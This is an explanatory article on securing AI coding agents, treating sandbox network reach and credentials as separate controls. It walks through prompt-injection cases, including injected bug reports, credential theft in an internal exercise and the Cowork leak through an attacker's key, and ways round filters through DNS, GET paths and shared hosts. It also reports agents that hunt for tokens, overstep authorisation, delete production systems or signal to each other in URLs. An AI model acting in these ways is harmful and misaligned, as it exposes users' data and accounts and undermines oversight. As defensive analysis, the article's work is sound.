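# Network reach and credentials in AI agent sandboxes: two separate security controls

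## Agents, sandboxes and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and running code to complete a task. That code can delete files or send data across the internet, so many developers run it in a sandbox, which is a restricted process, container or virtual machine. Two properties of a sandbox strongly affect how much harm an agent can cause. One is its network reach, the set of hosts (usually servers) that code inside it can exchange data with, directly or through another service. The other is the set of credentials its requests carry, meaning the API keys, tokens and private keys that a host accepts as proof of identity.

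A coding agent is a familiar kind of agent and serves as the example throughout. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug in a private repository, where a program's export function drops the last row of every report. The agent reads the bug report and the source code, installs the packages the program needs, edits a file and runs the tests. Then it opens a pull request, a proposal on a code-hosting site such as GitHub to merge the change into the main version of the code.

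### From tool call to server

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the harness, runs the tools. The harness sends the model a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the developer's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a shell command that runs the tests. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

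The sandbox applies when the harness runs a command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox built for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The operating system lets commands change files only in the working directory and connect only to approved servers. Both limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts. This matters for the bug fix because installing a package can run code that neither the developer nor the model has read. The sandbox needs both limits. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the developer's SSH keys, which log in to other machines. If only the network were restricted, the agent could use its file access to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

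Opening the pull request takes an outbound connection, one that a program inside the sandbox starts to a machine outside it. The request travels over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's ordinary protocol:

1. A command-line tool in the sandbox looks up GitHub's host name and gets back a numeric address.
2. The tool connects to that address. The server presents a certificate as proof that it controls the host name, and the two sides agree on encryption keys. A machine that relays the traffic can see the address and usually the host name, but it cannot read what follows.
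3. The tool sends the request itself: a method (POST, for creating something), a path that identifies the repository, several headers, and a body with the title and branch of the pull request. One of the headers carries a credential.
4. GitHub's server decrypts the request, looks up the credential and checks whether the account behind it may open pull requests in that repository. It then creates the pull request or returns an error.

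The credential is typically a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it, from any machine. GitHub's server handles a request the same way whether it comes from the developer, the agent or a thief with a copy of the token.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that reaches the model through a file, web page, tool result or pasted prompt and makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes a stranger's input as a command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) attributes the weakness to two facts: everything the harness collects ends up in one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Pirch and colleagues tested four general-purpose assistants of the kind people run on their own machines, and all four put trusted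 and untrusted data into a single shared context. Security rules in the standing instructions do not fix this, because only the model applies them and later text can override them.

The bug fix gives an attacker several openings. Outsiders may be able to file bug reports. The packages come with documentation written by strangers, and their code can print any message to the terminal. Suppose the bug report ends with a paragraph asking AI assistants to upload the project's configuration files for "diagnosis". If the model complies, it exfiltrates the data, meaning it moves the data to a place where an attacker can read it.

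Training has made models much harder to hijack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the model to take the harmful action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The attack success rate was roughly 0.1% on single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the attack as they go.

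The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an earlier model, and its *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives them for Claude Opus 5, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. The test covered Claude Code in "auto mode", where a classifier reviews the agent's actions, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with and without its own automatic reviewer.

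| Model | Test | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% after 1 attempt, 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
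| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | Trajectory Labs | 0 of 720 attempts | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | Trajectory Labs | 5.83% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | Trajectory Labs | 19.03% | Anthropic |

Only rows that use the same test can be compared directly. The number of attempts also matters a great deal, and attackers often get many. If 10,000 agents read the same poisoned documentation and the 0.1% rate held outside the laboratory, about ten would follow the injected instructions.

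The zeros are also limited evidence. Trajectory Labs used attacks that had been tuned against Opus 4.7, an older model outside the test, so the results show how well attacks carry over to new models more than how those models would hold up against an attacker who keeps adjusting the text to the model being attacked. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 distinct scenarios, a small sample of what strangers might write. Anthropic called the later Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. But PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, records successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, just as Anthropic has an interest in low numbers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December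 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Asking a person, or another model

The oldest safeguard in coding agents is to ask the user before each risky step, but it quickly becomes less effective. Anthropic found in its usage data that people approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, a problem usually called approval fatigue. By August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

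Most permission prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment that Anthropic reported alongside the 97% figure is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer would, but even a much higher refusal rate would not make human approval a dependable barrier.

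Auto mode uses a classifier, itself a language model, to decide whether to allow an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of tools, so neither of those can lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a second stage reasons about what was flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. They let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts and 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised.

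That last figure, which Anthropic repeated in May, is based on 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

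Newer results are better, though they measure different things. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the paid testers. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fell from 12% to 7%. So an automatic approver now seems to do much better than a tired human. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

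### Limits that do not depend on judgment

Some attacks are hard for either the model or a classifier to detect. In February 2026, as part of an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step was to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, checking whether the action matched the user's wishes would not have caught it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack: a filesystem boundary that kept the credentials file out of reach, or an outbound filter that blocked the upload.

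Such limits are also useful when there is no attacker. Anthropic distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a model that pursues goals of its own, which the company says it does not currently see in practice. One entry in its incident log describes an agent that hit a login error and, with no attacker involved, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. Whatever prompted the search, it would have found nothing if the sandbox had contained no other tokens, which is part of the case for keeping credentials outside.

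The operating system can refuse a connection regardless of why the agent requested it. Pirch and colleagues recommend treating the model as operating systems have long treated users, as an untrusted party whose every action must pass through a mediator. Hard limits still fail through bugs and loose settings, but a well-phrased request does not weaken them. They can also make an agent more convenient to use. In its own use, Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay inside the boundaries no longer need a person's approval.

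### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

Willison's "lethal trifecta" helps in deciding what to limit. It is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, fetch the data and send it out. A single tool can provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to GitHub. An agent using it could read public issues that anyone can file, access private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed their contents.

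His advice to users is to avoid combining the three capabilities. That is hard to follow for the bug fix, because the agent needs the private code, packages from strangers and contact with GitHub to deliver its work. Removing any of the three capabilities would stop the job, so in practice a designer has to narrow one of them. The trifecta also describes only data theft. An injected instruction to delete a database does its damage without sending anything out.

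The second idea is older and also covers damage. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, the program that translates source code into a runnable form, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

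The compiler was allowed to write to that file, but the user was not. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one applied to a given file. He considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea because some users had legitimate reasons to write in that directory and the list of sensitive files would keep changing. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler could write the debugging output only to that file.

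*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the code-security company Semgrep, applies the story to AI agents, and the story closely fits the bug fix. The stranger who wrote the bug report cannot read the private repository, but the agent can, because the developer lent it that authority. Hardy's compiler needed a particular file name before it misused its authority, whereas an agent may need only a persuasive paragraph. The agent's requests to GitHub carry the same token whether they follow the developer's instructions or the stranger's.

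## Why reaching a host and holding a credential are separate questions

Every request that the agent sends during the bug fix combines a host, a credential and an operation. For the pull request, the host is GitHub, the credential is the developer's token and the operation is creating a pull request. The action is possible only if three conditions hold:

1. The host is within the sandbox's reach.
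2. The credential is available to the request.
3. The host permits that operation to the holder of that credential.

Let *R* be the set of hosts the agent can reach and *C* the set of available credentials, counting "no credential" as a member. Let *P*(*h*, *c*) be the set of operations that host *h* permits to whoever presents credential *c*. The agent can perform operation *o* on host *h* with credential *c* exactly when *h* ∈ *R*, *c* ∈ *C* and *o* ∈ *P*(*h*, *c*). An egress allowlist, which lists the only hosts the sandbox may contact, changes *R*. Moving the developer's token out of the sandbox changes *C*. The host's rules determine *P*, though the developer can often narrow it by choosing a token with fewer permissions.

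Either of the first two conditions can hold without the other. A laptop with open internet access can reach GitHub even if its owner has no account there, and a valid password for a company's internal database is useless on a network with no route to the database. Companies that run sandboxes also separate the two controls. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), written for the hosting company Vercel, lists where code can connect and which credentials it can use as separate things to control. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* treats restricting network access and protecting credentials as separate tasks.

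One program can enforce both controls, as Vercel's firewall does, but it has to decide two things about each request: whether it may reach the host, and which credential, if any, it may use. An ordinary firewall decides only the first. Simedw's blog post *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* points out that a firewall rule allowing connections to Anthropic's API allows every operation on that API, with any credential.

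Code in a sandbox can use a credential that is not stored there. For example, Docker's sandbox can forward a connection to the SSH agent, a program on the developer's machine that signs login requests with a private key. Code in the sandbox cannot read the key, but it can request signatures, so a hijacked AI agent could log in to other machines as the developer while the connection lasts.

### Four sources of credentials

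The simplest case is a credential that the developer gives the agent, such as the GitHub token for the pull request.

The agent may also find credentials that nobody meant it to use. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files that commonly hold them, including `.env` files with API keys and database passwords, the settings files of cloud and package tools, and private keys. Many of these files are in or near a project's source code, so an agent with read-only access to the code may still be able to read and use the credentials.

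In the third case, the attacker supplies the credential. The attacker opens an account at a host that the sandbox can reach and puts a valid key for that account in the injected text. The agent then uses the key to upload the developer's files to the attacker's account, which is how files leaked from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Hiding the developer's credentials doesn't prevent this, because the agent uses the attacker's key instead.

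Some requests need no credential. Anyone can download packages from a public registry, and an attacker can run a server that accepts uploads without a credential.

### Three hosts, eight pairs

Suppose the sandbox for the bug fix has an allowlist of three hosts: the code host (GitHub), a package registry and the model API. The model API is on the list because the harness, which uses it to call the model, often runs inside the sandbox too. The developer has credentials for the code host and the model API but no account at the registry.

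The attacker can open an account at all three hosts, so a request can carry the developer's credential, the attacker's credential or none. The developer has no registry credential, so there are eight possible combinations of host and credential option. Two use the developer's credentials, three use the attacker's and three use none.

The task needs only three of the eight: the code host with the developer's token, the registry with no credential, and the model API with the developer's key. In the table below, "open" means the sandbox lets the request through. The host may still refuse it, as a model API normally does when a request has no credential.

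| Host | Credential | Needed for the task | Allowlist alone | Developer's credentials removed, no allowlist | Allowlist with one permitted credential per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Developer's | Yes | Open | Closed | Open |
| Code host | Attacker's | No | Open | Open | Closed |
| Code host | None | No | Open | Open | Closed |
| Package registry | Attacker's | No | Open | Open | Closed |
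| Package registry | None | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| Model API | Developer's | Yes | Open | Closed | Open |
| Model API | Attacker's | No | Open | Open | Closed |
| Model API | None | No | Open | Open | Closed |
| **Pairs open** | | **3** | **8** | **6, plus all other hosts** | **3** |

An allowlist alone blocks every unapproved host, including any server the attacker runs. That is a large gain, but it leaves all eight pairs open at the approved hosts. The three pairs with the attacker's credential are the most worrying for data theft, because the agent could copy private source code into the attacker's repository, publish it as a package under the attacker's name, or upload it to the attacker's account at the model company. After the Cowork leak, Anthropic concluded that it was better to think of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, because the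 entry exposes every function the host offers.

Removing the developer's credentials without adding an allowlist leaves six of the eight pairs open, along with every other host on the internet. It also stops the job, because it closes two of the three pairs the job needs. The usual remedy is a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that holds the real credentials and adds them to approved requests. The broker restores the two missing pairs, but if it passes all other requests through unchanged, all eight are open again. The agent can no longer copy the developer's tokens, but it can still use a key that the attacker supplies.

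To allow only the three necessary pairs, a control has to check the host and the credential together. A proxy outside the sandbox can do this by removing any credential a request carries and adding the one permitted for that host, or by rejecting any request with the wrong credential. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) describes the first method for calls to a model API.

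Separate lists of permitted hosts and permitted credentials cannot limit the agent to the three intended pairs of host and credential. Even if the sandbox could keep the attacker's credentials out, combining the three hosts with the developer's credentials or none would allow five pairs, because the agent could also contact the code host and the model API anonymously. Those two extra pairs are fairly harmless. But if the developer had both a work account and a personal account at the code host, the lists would also allow the personal account, and an injected instruction could make the agent copy company code to it.

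The proxy also has to check every place where a host accepts credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, lets a client put the token in a header, in a form in the request's body or in the web address, though it discourages the last two. If a host accepts all three, a proxy that replaces only the header could still let an attacker's token through in the address.

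Even the three necessary pairs make harm possible, because each one allows every operation the host permits with that credential. For example, the developer's token might be able to delete the repository or make it public, though the bug fix requires neither.

### Wide or narrow reach, strong or no credentials

Network reach and credentials are both matters of degree, but the extremes show what each control contributes. In this section, "no credentials" means the agent has none of the developer's credentials, though an attacker can still supply one.

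If a sandbox has wide network reach and holds strong credentials, the worst outcome is a lasting takeover of the developer's accounts. Code in the sandbox can read the token and send it to the attacker's server. Tuttle warns that the attacker can then use it long after the sandbox has stopped.

If the agent has wide reach but no credentials, the main danger is the theft of every file it can read, since an attacker's server can accept uploads without a login. The agent could also probe a company's internal services or attack other systems on the internet. Internal services are a particular concern because some accept requests from any machine on the company's network without a credential.

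An agent that can reach only a few hosts can still destroy a production system if it holds strong credentials. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, which had the same access as the engineer using it. While working on a bug, Kiro deleted the production environment to rebuild it. Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, was down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's regions in mainland China. Docker has a commercial interest in such stories. In its account, there was no attacker and no data left the system. An allowlist would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent had to reach the same cloud service to make any repair.

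An agent with narrow reach and no credentials can do the least harm. The worst outcome is probably that private files leak through an approved host, either under the attacker's credential or through a function that doesn't require one. The attacker cannot use the agent to change the developer's repositories or cloud systems. But someone else would have to open the pull request for the agent's work.

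A narrow allowlist mainly protects data, while removing credentials mainly protects accounts. Neither protection is complete, and an allowlist is especially weak at protecting credentials. For example, an injected instruction could make the agent post the developer's GitHub token in a public comment on GitHub, which is an approved host. Because it is a bearer token, the attacker can copy it and send requests to GitHub from another machine. Those requests don't pass through the sandbox, so its allowlist can't block them.

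In terms of the triple, the attacker's machine has its own *R*, the whole public internet, and its *C* now includes the developer's token. The attacker can therefore use stolen credentials that are useless inside the sandbox. For example, an agent that finds a cloud key in a settings file cannot use it if the allowlist excludes the cloud provider, but an attacker who obtains the key can use it from their own machine.

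A host can reduce this risk by making tokens expire quickly, accepting them only from certain network addresses, or requiring proof that the sender holds a separate key. The example token in Jones and Hardt's standard lasts an hour. These restrictions belong to the credential and the host that checks it, so they still apply after the token leaves the sandbox.

### When reaching a host yields a credential

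Although the two conditions are logically distinct, one action can change which actions are possible next. The best-known example is the cloud metadata service, from which a rented server gets information about itself. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), its address is 169.254.169.254, which only software on that server can contact directly. The service's replies include temporary credentials for the server's role, the set of permissions that the customer has assigned to it. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that customers therefore don't have to store long-lived credentials on each server. But in the service's original version, anyone who could get a request to that address could obtain the credentials.

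In March 2019, an intruder used the metadata service to steal data on about 106 million customers of the American bank Capital One. According to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), the bank had misconfigured a web application firewall, which filters malicious requests to a website, and as a result the firewall relayed the intruder's requests to the metadata service. In this kind of attack, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker gets a server to send a request on their behalf.

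In *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, Neto, Madnick and colleagues use the FBI's complaint to reconstruct the theft. The first command obtained credentials, the second listed the bank's storage folders, and the third copied their contents. The commands worked because the firewall's role had permission to list and read all the stored files. Some of the data was encrypted, but the bank said the intruder's access also made it possible to decrypt it.

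Capital One learned of the theft only in July, after an outsider emailed it. The intruder took data from more than 30 organisations in all, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. The bank paid an $80 million fine and settled customer lawsuits for $190 million.

Amazon blamed the misconfigured firewall and denied that its metadata service had caused the breach in any way. Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare, argued that AWS could have required extra identifying information in each request to the service, as Google already did. Capital One did misconfigure the firewall and give it far too much access, but a relayed request would have been much less useful if the metadata service had required more than a connection.

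In November 2019, AWS's *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service* announced a version of the service that requires a secret session token. PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* linked the change to the type of error behind the Capital One breach. To get a token, software sends a PUT request, a type that misconfigured firewalls rarely relay. It must then include the token in every later request. The service refuses to issue a token if the PUT request has a header that proxies normally add when forwarding traffic. By default, the network also discards the reply containing the token if it travels beyond the server.

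AWS chose this design over a fixed header because it had found many SSRF flaws that let attackers set headers themselves. But it left the old version enabled by default. AWS did not announce until 2023 that new server types would support only the new version by default, and customers could still turn the old one back on (InfoQ, 2023).

The session token stops most requests relayed from outside, but an agent's code already runs on the machine and can request a token like any other program. This affects Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, which has a similar metadata service inside each virtual machine. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code in the machine can obtain the role's credentials, whatever network mode the customer has chosen. A sandbox could therefore hold a credential even if the developer stores no keys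 in it and restricts its connections.

AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* states that the part of the platform that hosts agents has required the session-token version since 30 June 2026. Even so, AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* repeats the warning and advises customers to give the role only the permissions the agent needs. If the agent needs no role, the customer can leave the role without useful permissions. A filter that can see a server's traffic can also block the metadata address, as simedw's proxy does.

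### When a credential widens reach

A credential can also affect which hosts an agent can reach. In simedw's system, each run of an agent gets a short-lived token for logging in to the egress proxy, the program through which all outbound traffic must pass. The token identifies the customer and the run's rights, and the proxy uses it to decide which hosts the agent may contact. If an agent obtained a token from a run with a longer allowlist, and the proxy accepted it, the agent could reach more hosts. The proxy can prevent this by accepting each token only from the sandbox that received it.

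An ordinary credential can also let an agent reach more hosts. An SSH key may open a session on a machine with unrestricted internet access. A GitHub token may allow the agent to start an automated job on another server, which can then contact hosts that the sandbox cannot. Anthropic advises developers who give an agent broad credentials for an approved host to make sure the agent cannot use that host to trigger other network requests. The allowlist still works as designed, but it covers only the sandbox's direct connections.

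A designer can account for these effects by applying the three conditions repeatedly. In the first pass, the designer starts with the hosts the sandbox can initially reach and the credentials it initially holds, and identifies every possible action. If any of those actions would yield a new credential or a route to a new host, the designer adds it and checks again, until nothing new appears. For Capital One's firewall, a designer would have found a route to the metadata service and the role's credentials in the first pass, and access to the customer files in the second.

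## How an outbound filter works and what it misses

Developers usually limit a sandbox's network reach with an outbound filter, a program that checks each connection that code in the sandbox tries to open. A default-deny filter refuses every connection that no rule allows, so the code can't reach a host that nobody thought about. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) count such a filter as one of four safeguards for a coding agent, alongside the container, a store for credentials and a local copy of the code repository. Their open-source system, Terok, uses the filter to limit where the agent can send data or direct an attack, and which servers it can download code from.

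### One connection, step by step

During the bug fix, the agent runs an installer to fetch the packages the program needs. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox handles the installer's connection to the package registry roughly like this:

1. The installer runs in its own network namespace, a private set of network connections that the operating system gives to a group of programs. This namespace has no route to any outside machine. A proxy setting tells the installer to send its web traffic to a port inside the sandbox.
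2. A relay program passes the traffic from that port to a Unix domain socket, a connection point through which programs on one computer exchange data. The egress proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, is at the other end.
3. The installer requests a connection to the registry and states the registry's host name.
4. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses the connection or asks the user.
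5. If the name is on the list, the proxy connects to the registry and copies the encrypted data in both directions without being able to read it.

Traffic has to go through the proxy because the sandbox has no direct route out. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for containers. With networking switched off, direct connections and name lookups fail, and the container can reach other hosts only through the proxy's socket.

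A proxy setting alone is much weaker, because a program can ignore it. Most common tools, including pip, npm and git, follow the setting, but the `fetch()` function in Node.js ignores it by default, and malicious code could ignore it on purpose. On a machine with an ordinary internet connection, a program that ignores the setting connects directly and bypasses the allowlist. In a sandbox without a route, the same program gets an error.

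Vercel gets the same result without a proxy setting. Tuttle explains that the host machine redirects every outbound TCP connection (which web traffic normally uses) and every name lookup to a firewall outside the virtual machine. Code in the sandbox cannot switch the firewall off, even with full administrative rights there. Docker blocks raw connections to external services, so its agents must use an HTTP proxy on the host.

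Even a strictly enforced filter covers only the programs inside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's web-fetching tool, which has separate domain rules. A developer who wants to limit the whole agent has to configure both.

A filter also needs a safe default for missing settings. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the open-source program behind Claude Code's sandbox. If a policy listed no allowed domains, the program did not properly enforce the network restriction, so code could reach the network even if the developer meant to allow no access. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug. Vercel's firewall blocks everything when a policy is empty, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*.

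Allowlists also tend to grow. Claude Code and Terok can both ask the user about an unlisted host, and a Claude Code user can approve it permanently. Because of approval fatigue, a list may be much longer after months of use than any one task needs. Administrators can configure Claude Code to block unlisted domains without asking.

### Addresses, host names and whole requests

A filter can check a connection's IP address, its host name or the whole request. The table shows which differences in the bug fix each kind of filter can detect.

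| Difference | Address filter | Host-name filter | Request filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub or an attacker's own server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two websites at the same address | No | Yes, if the client states the true name | Yes |
| The developer's repository or a stranger's, both on GitHub | No | No | Yes |
| Reading a page or opening a pull request | No | No | Yes |
| The developer's credential or an attacker's | No | No | Yes |

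Address filters take little compute and work with any protocol, because every packet carries its destination address. Tuttle recommends them for private networks and other infrastructure with fixed addresses. They work poorly for public services, because a large service's addresses change and one address may serve many unrelated sites. A rule broad enough to keep GitHub working could also allow connections to hosts that the developer never considered.

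Adding address rules to host-name rules can defeat the host-name rules. Vercel's platform applies the two independently, so code can reach any machine in an allowed address range by its IP address and skip the host-name check. That traffic also bypasses the firewall's credential injection. A rule that allows every address opens the whole internet, even if the domain list is short.

Host-name filters fit public services better. Claude Code's proxy uses the host name that the program gives when it requests a connection. Vercel's firewall reads the name from the Server Name Indication (SNI) field, which the client normally sends unencrypted at the start of the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up encryption. Neither method requires decryption, so ordinary encrypted web traffic works without extra certificates.

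The SNI method works only on encrypted connections. Vercel cannot filter plain HTTP by domain, so developers have to allow it by address instead. The database Postgres needs special handling because it starts encryption only after the connection is open. Vercel supports this but refuses Postgres connections that never become encrypted.

The filter needs TLS interception to check anything beyond the host name. In TLS interception, the proxy presents the client with its own certificate for the registry's name, decrypts the request, checks or changes it, and sends it to the real registry over a second encrypted connection. The client accepts the proxy's certificate only if it trusts the certificate authority that issued it. Vercel creates a separate authority for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops. It intercepts traffic only for domains whose rules require it.

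When a proxy intercepts traffic, a program with its own list of trusted authorities will reject the proxy's certificate until someone adds the new authority to that list. Some interception proxies also mishandle compressed data, so Anthropic provides a setting that turns off compression for some of Claude Code's requests. Interception can also weaken security by preventing clients from checking whether a certificate's issuer has revoked it, for instance after a thief copied the matching private key. Anthropic notes that networks that inspect TLS usually cannot answer such checks, so one of its products skips them by default on Windows when it downloads packages with the package manager conda.

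The proxy also becomes a valuable target for attackers because it handles decrypted requests and any credentials in them. That is a good reason to decrypt traffic only where a rule requires it. In the bug fix, a developer might decrypt traffic to GitHub, where the path and the credential matter, and filter other hosts by name.

Request rules are also easy to misread. In Vercel's firewall, a rule can select requests by path, method, query parameters or headers, and then add a credential or forward the request to another proxy. Requests that match no rule still go to the approved host unchanged, so a rule for one repository's path does not block requests to other repositories. To block them, the developer has to add a final rule that rejects everything the earlier rules did not handle.

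A filter can also change during a task. Vercel lets a developer install packages with the network open and then close it without restarting the sandbox. The cloud version of Codex runs its setup scripts with full internet access before the agent starts work under tighter limits. For the bug fix, the developer could remove the registry from the allowlist before the agent reads the bug report. This protects against injected text in the report, but not against a malicious package that runs its own code during installation, while the network is still open.

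### Limits on HTTP methods

Some filters let an agent read from the web but not change anything there. The HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS retrieve information, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE usually create, change or remove something. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that restricts Codex's cloud tasks to the three reading methods. The command-line version of Codex has a similar "limited" mode. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) explains that an encrypted connection hides the method, so the proxy must decrypt HTTPS traffic to distinguish a GET from a POST. Limited mode also disables SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy cannot determine whether an encrypted SOCKS5 connection is read-only.

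In OpenAI's example of a prompt injection, a bug report includes a script that sends the latest commit message to an outside server in a POST request. Either the method limit or an allowlist that left out the server would block the request.

A GET request sends data out as well as fetching it. The path and query string in its web address can hold almost any text, and the request also includes headers. The server receives all of this before it replies, and many servers log the addresses that clients request. An API key fits in one address, and a longer file can be split across several requests. OpenAI observed agents in its own training runs passing messages to one another in the paths of web addresses.

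Limiting which HTTP methods an agent can use prevents damage better than it prevents theft. An agent restricted to read-only methods normally cannot delete a repository or overwrite a file on a server, although some badly designed services change data in response to a GET. Whether the agent can send stolen data out still depends mostly on which hosts it can reach.

A read-only limit on every host would also stop the bug fix, because opening a pull request and calling the model both use POST. The developer would have to allow POST at the code host and the model API while keeping the registry read-only. Vercel supports this by giving each domain its own rules.

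### Name lookups, redirects and shared hosts

Even a correct allowlist can miss traffic. Before connecting to a host, a program usually sends the host name to a resolver, a server that finds the matching address. The resolver may forward the host name to a name server that the domain's owner runs. If an attacker owns the domain, the host name can carry data to the attacker, even if the filter would block a connection to that host.

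One defence is to disable DNS lookups in the sandbox and let the proxy resolve approved names. Another is to filter lookups with the same list as connections, as Vercel does. Vercel warns that a policy that allows only address ranges, with no domains, leaves lookups unrestricted even if every range is private.

An approved name can also resolve to an unexpected address. Whoever controls a domain's DNS records can point its name at a machine on the company's internal network. A filter that checks only the name would allow the connection, so the filter should also check the address the lookup returns. Vercel's firewall checks both, and a blocked address range overrides an allowed domain.

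A redirect, which is a reply that directs the client to another address, can lead to a blocked site if the filter checks only the first address. If a program in the sandbox follows the redirect, the new request goes through the filter like any other. But a page-fetching service outside the sandbox may check only the original address and then follow the redirect on the agent's behalf. Such a service should check every new address before it connects. Redirects also lengthen allowlists, because a download may start at one domain and finish at another. For instance, GitHub serves many files from githubusercontent.com, so some downloads fail if a developer allows only github.com.

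A short list of allowed domains can permit more than it appears to, because some domains host content from many users. OpenAI's preset list of common software sources for Codex has about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. Docker warns that allowing a domain such as github.com allows everything on it, including other users' material, and an attacker with an account there could receive data through it. The best remedy is to allow a narrower host name. For example, Amazon's S3 storage service can give each storage folder its own host name, so a developer can allow only one folder. Where all customers share a host name, only a request filter can separate them.

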